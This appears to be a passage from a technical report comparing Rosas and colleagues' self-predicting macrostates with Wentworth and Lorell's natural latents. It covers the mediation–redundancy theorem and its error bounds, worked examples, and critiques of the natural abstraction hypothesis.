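A forecaster wants to predict the later values of a macrostate without tracking the microstate, and Rosas and colleagues have proved results about when this is possible. Someone who has to communicate with other modellers wants their models to contain a variable that matches the macrostate, even if those models look quite different. Wentworth and Lorell have proved results about this second purpose. A macrostate can serve one purpose perfectly and be useless for the other.

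Numbers without a named source are again calculations for this report.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem relates two variables, Λ and Λ′, over the same parts X_1 and X_2. If Λ mediates between the parts, and Λ′ is redundant, meaning that either part alone determines it, then Λ determines Λ′.

Someone who knows Λ must also know Λ′. If they were unsure of Λ′, looking at X_1 would settle its value. This would rule out some values of X_2 that they had thought possible, because X_2 also determines Λ′. Mediation rules this out, since it means that X_1 gives no information about X_2 to anyone who knows Λ.

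An approximate version follows from splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into what X_1 would remove and what would remain:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X_1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X_1, Λ).

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X_1). The term before it is at most I(X_1; X_2, Λ′ | Λ), because including X_2 can't reduce the information shared with X_1. By the chain rule, this larger quantity equals the mediation error of Λ plus I(X_1; Λ′ | X_2, Λ), which is at most H(Λ′ | X_2). Hence

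H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X_1; X_2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X_1) + H(Λ′ | X_2).

The right-hand side is at most the mediation error of Λ plus twice the redundancy error of Λ′, the bound Wentworth and Lorell use.

In the example of two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the median of the first batch has a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median. Keeping the two redundancy terms separate halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median with certainty. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

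For a macrostate across time, an exact mediator leaves at most H(Z_0 | X_T) of uncertainty about Z_0, which is the single redundancy error. No smaller bound is possible, because the later microstate X_T is itself an exact mediator and leaves exactly that much uncertainty.

The next table applies the bound to variables from earlier examples.

| Variable | Parts | Entropy (bits) | Most uncertainty that the bound allows an exact mediator to leave (bits) |
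|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of an ordered magnet, β = 1.5 | Two halves | 1 | below 0.002 |
| Direction of a disordered magnet, β = 0.5 | Two halves | 1 | 1.3 |
| Count of 1,000 particles at equilibrium | Two halves | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Bit that flips with probability 0.0001 | Two times, 20 steps apart | 1 | 0.021 |
| Bit that flips with probability 0.1 | Two times, 20 steps apart | 1 | 1.0 |

A bound as large as the entropy guarantees nothing. The particle count and both bits are exactly lumpable, but of these three only the slow bit has a useful bound. The direction of the ordered magnet has the best bound in the table, although it is not exactly lumpable.

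### When one modeller can rely on another's variables

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two modellers, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same environment. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in the two parts.
- They agree on how to divide their observations into those parts.
- The latents in each model mediate between the parts, so neither model leaves any dependence between them unexplained.

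Bob's latents are otherwise unrestricted, and Alice doesn't need to know what they are. Under these assumptions, she can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The theorem about mediators proves the "if" half. The "only if" half follows from two unhelpful choices that Bob could make. He could use X_1 itself as his latent, since anyone who knows X_1 has nothing more to learn about it from X_2, or, by the same argument, he could use X_2. If Bob's latent is to determine Alice's in both cases, X_1 and X_2 must each determine hers, which is the redundancy condition.

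This direction of translation relies on Alice's latent being redundant and Bob's latent being a mediator. A constant would also translate perfectly, because it contains nothing to recover. The mediation of Alice's latent guarantees that it determines any redundant variable Bob might define, so she can't be missing a fact that both parts reveal.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to protect their concepts against changes of theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory makes the same predictions and explains all the dependence between those parts. The new theory's latents must then determine any natural latent of the old one, even if the two theories look very different. For example, a new theory of the ordered magnet might describe it by its exact magnetisation one step earlier. That variable mediates between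 the magnet's two halves, so it determines the magnet's present direction almost perfectly.

The guarantee weakens if Bob's model leaves some dependence unexplained, because his mediation error is added to the bound. In the ordered magnet, a model with no latent has a mediation error of 1.005 bits. The bound then exceeds the direction's 1 bit of entropy, as it should, because the model contains nothing from which to recover the direction.

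Using more parts also weakens the guarantee. Splitting one part into two never lowers either error. The mediation error grows by whatever dependence the two pieces still have given the latent, and the redundancy error can grow because neither piece reveals more about the latent than the whole did. Grouping observations into a few large parts helps, but Alice and Bob would both have to accept the grouping.

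In the urn model, the particle count is a lumpable macrostate that isn't redundant. At equilibrium the particles' positions are independent, so Bob can satisfy every assumption with a model that has no latent. His model then has no explanatory variable that determines the count, and all 6.0 bits of uncertainty about it remain. Bob can still count the particles if he can see all of them, because he and Alice agree on what the particles might do.

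### What self-prediction allows

Rosas and colleagues' case for self-contained macrostates, which the microstate can't help to predict, rests on what people can do with them.

One use of lumpability is simulation. Rosas and colleagues describe a model of refugee movements in which each person leaves a location with a probability that depends on conditions there and moves to a neighbouring one. Aid agencies need to know only how many people each camp will hold. Under certain conditions the list of camp populations is lumpable, so a program can simulate the populations directly and obtain exactly the same probabilities for them as a simulation of every person, even if one camp's population can't be inferred from another's. The computation needed for the full simulation rises in proportion to the number of people, while that for the reduced one depends mainly on the number of locations.

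The saving can be much larger for someone who has to infer a system's state from noisy measurements. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* considers an observer of the urn model who keeps a probability for each of the 2^n possible arrangements of n particles, compared with n + 1 possible counts. The paper estimates that a supercomputer doing 10^18 operations per second would need fourteen days for one update with 40 particles and about forty thousand years with 50. Updating the probabilities of the counts would take a few femtoseconds.

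Those estimates include a transition between every pair of arrangements, but the urn model allows at most n + 1 transitions from each arrangement. A program that skipped the impossible transitions could handle 50 particles in about 0.06 seconds. Using the count still has a real advantage, because even this program would need about four million years for 100 particles.

The shortcut requires that the measurement errors and the observer's initial beliefs be symmetric across particles, and that the observer use only the total of the individual readings. The separate readings would give a better estimate of the count. Lumpability lets the observer update beliefs about the count with little computation, but it doesn't ensure that a summary of the measurements is as informative as the measurements themselves.

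Perhaps the strongest argument for self-prediction is that it is useful for control. Someone who wants to influence later particle counts in the urn model can't do better than setting the present count, and it doesn't matter which particles they move to do so. Rosas and colleagues point out that living things can mostly act only on coarse variables. Heating a glass of water is much easier than changing the momentum of one molecule in it, so a creature benefits from an environment in which coarse actions have reliable coarse effects.

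This kind of control requires strong lumpability, which makes the probabilities for the next block the same whichever state in the current block the experimenter chooses. In Rosas and colleagues' weakly lumpable chain, an experimenter who sets the block by always choosing state 1 guarantees that the next block is the same, but a model fitted to the undisturbed chain would give that outcome a probability of one half.

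Rosas and colleagues add that their causal guarantee applies only if the observer's description of the microstate is complete. Otherwise, self-prediction shows only that no variable observed so far improves the forecast. In the copied-bit system, suppose the first component redraws the switch W after each step and nobody can observe W. To every observer, the next value of S is a fair coin toss, and S seems lumpable. An instrument that reveals W would raise the closure error from zero to 1 bit. The instrument would not change whether S is a natural latent between the parts as originally observed, because that depends only on the joint distribution of those observations.

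### Prediction at one level or agreement between observers

The two programmes treat copies differently. Rosas and colleagues consider a system with two copies of the same process. Each copy predicts itself, so a list of self-contained levels would include both, which they regard as counting one process twice. Pure noise also qualifies as self-contained, since a sequence of independent coin tosses is as predictable from its own past as from anything else. To address both problems, they compare levels by their causal states, so that the two copies count as performing the same computation and the noise counts as equivalent to a constant.

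According to Wentworth and Lorell, copies make a variable easy to communicate. If each part contains one copy, the copied variable is an exact natural latent between them. Noise also qualifies if both parts contain the same noise, because two observers would agree on its value even though neither could predict it. In the copied-bit example, everyone sees the same S but can only guess its next value.

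A supporter of self-prediction can argue that redundancy excludes too much. Physicists regard the number of particles in a chamber as a macroscopic variable, and it obeys a simple law of its own. Parity, like any other synergistic feature, can be conserved forever and still fail redundancy between components. Self-prediction allows all of these and requires no agreement about how to divide the system.

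But a forecast from a macrostate is useful only to someone who knows the macrostate's present value. To learn the parity of a row of coins, an observer has to see every coin. Redundancy determines whether people with limited access to the system can use the forecast. Particle counts can also be more redundant than the equilibrium example suggests. If an experimenter fills the chambers so that every fraction of particles in the first one is equally likely, two halves of 1,000 particles share about 3.4 bits of information about that fraction, which makes an estimate of it worth communicating.

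Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give observers a role within the self-prediction approach. They propose that investigators start with the variables they can measure and care about, then add others until the resulting states form a Markov process. Good macrostates are the partitions at which adding variables stops. The starting point depends on the observer, but the dynamics determine which refinements it needs, and there is a unique coarsest such refinement.

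Shalizi and Moore's proposal allows several valid descriptions of the same system. A fluid has a thermodynamic description in terms of its total energy and volume, and a finer hydrodynamic one in terms of local densities, and experiments support both. They take this as evidence against a purely objective account, which would have to single out one level. They are just as critical of a purely subjective account, because if entropy measured only an observer's ignorance, an ice cube would melt when someone became sufficiently ignorant of it.

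Shalizi and Moore do not compare macrostates across investigators. Two people who begin with different measurements can arrive at different macrostates, each of which predicts itself perfectly, with no guarantee that either determines the other. Someone choosing a macrostate for a simulation can ignore this problem, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a stranger's model contains the same concept. Self-prediction does not replace the agreement on parts that Wentworth and Lorell assume.

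### How much depends on the observer

Some critics doubt that either condition identifies anything in nature, because people choose how to coarse-grain. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) questions whether classical mechanics contains an objective boundary between the microscopic and macroscopic scales. Even if such a boundary existed, it wouldn't explain why physicists should coarse-grain position and momentum but not energy.

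A 2026 critique raises the same objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same high-level concepts. It accepts the theorems about natural latents but disputes the assumption that the important features of the world generally satisfy the theorems' conditions. The critique argues that even the entropy of an ideal gas depends on how finely one divides the space of microstates, and observers could divide it differently. Temperature also has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature.

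Naturalness requires that the same value can be inferred from different parts of one system. Temperature can be inferred from separate regions of radiation at equilibrium, just as it can from separate regions of a molecular gas. The microscopic quantity used to infer it can differ between the two, so the point about photons is a weaker objection than it seems.

*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) answers the broader objection by conceding that the choice of partition has a human element but denying that this makes the resulting entropy subjective. Once people have chosen a question that interests them, the answer is objective. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) reports the philosopher Robertson's argument that a good coarse-graining is one that reveals autonomous macroscopic dynamics.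 She rejects limited measurement precision as a justification for coarse-graining, because it would make irreversibility look like an illusion or a human artefact. *Coarse grains* also starts from the dynamics, arguing that position emerges as a basis for grouping particles largely because their interactions are often local. This supports Wentworth's view that physics favours dividing a system into nearby regions.

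Autonomous dynamics alone can't settle the choice, however, because both bits of the two-bit chain are autonomous.

A small chaotic system, worked out for this report, shows how much the observer's precision matters. A particle's position is an infinite string of random binary digits. Each time step deletes the first digit and moves the others up one place. The particle also has a constant energy, which differs between particles. An instrument reads the energy and the first k digits of the position.

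If the instrument reads k digits, two readings taken T steps apart share k − T digits when T is less than k, and none otherwise. The energy is always perfectly redundant between the readings, and its mediation error is one bit for each shared digit. The energy therefore becomes an exact natural latent at lag k, which is lag 20 for an instrument that reads 20 digits and lag 50 for one that reads 50. With unlimited precision, it never becomes exact.

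The precision of the position reading therefore affects when the energy becomes a natural latent, but every finite-precision instrument that can read the energy eventually gives that same latent. If an instrument can't read the energy, the only natural latent at long lags is a constant. The energy is lumpable with any instrument, but the full reading isn't, because the microstate already contains the next digit that will come into view, which makes the closure error 1 bit. Robertson's view fits this example well, since limited precision produces a coarse-graining that doesn't predict its own future, while the energy, which is conserved, does.

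Wentworth has argued that pressure is useful even to someone whose goals concern only the position of one particular molecule. Unless that person has extremely precise measurements, he says, chaos prevents them from predicting the molecule's later position any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. He accepts that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can detect, but he expects capable observers to overcome many of the differences between them by building instruments and learning new concepts when they need them.

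One critic of Wentworth's earlier work on natural abstractions objected that a key theorem applied only to infinite collections of variables, and not to finite ones such as all the windows in the world. The theorem about mediators and redundant variables avoids this problem because it applies to as few as two parts and gives explicit error bounds. The critic also expected that conditions loose enough to include ordinary objects would allow a great many abstractions, and that a mind's design and goals would determine which ones it used.

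The approximate theorem guarantees much less agreement between latents as the conditions are loosened. If two latents over the same parts have mediation and redundancy errors of at most 0.1 bits, each latent leaves at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the other. With errors of 0.5 bits, the limit is 1.5 bits, which doesn't restrict a yes-or-no concept because its uncertainty is never more than 1 bit. The theorem gives no limit for latents over different parts.

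A different objection to self-prediction is that it has no clear connection to the appearance of something new, which many people associate with emergence. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that covers fields from physics to sociology, raises this objection to the closure conditions of Rosas and colleagues. A conserved quantity, for instance, predicts itself perfectly, but nothing new appears when it stays the same.

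The critic of Wentworth's earlier work also argued that his results assumed the existence of a small, easily computed summary of the data, when the real puzzle was why such summaries are so common. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. The translation theorem doesn't fill it, because it describes what Alice gains from a natural latent without showing that her environment contains one. Symmetry partly explains lumpability, but the particles at equilibrium show that symmetry doesn't guarantee an informative natural latent.
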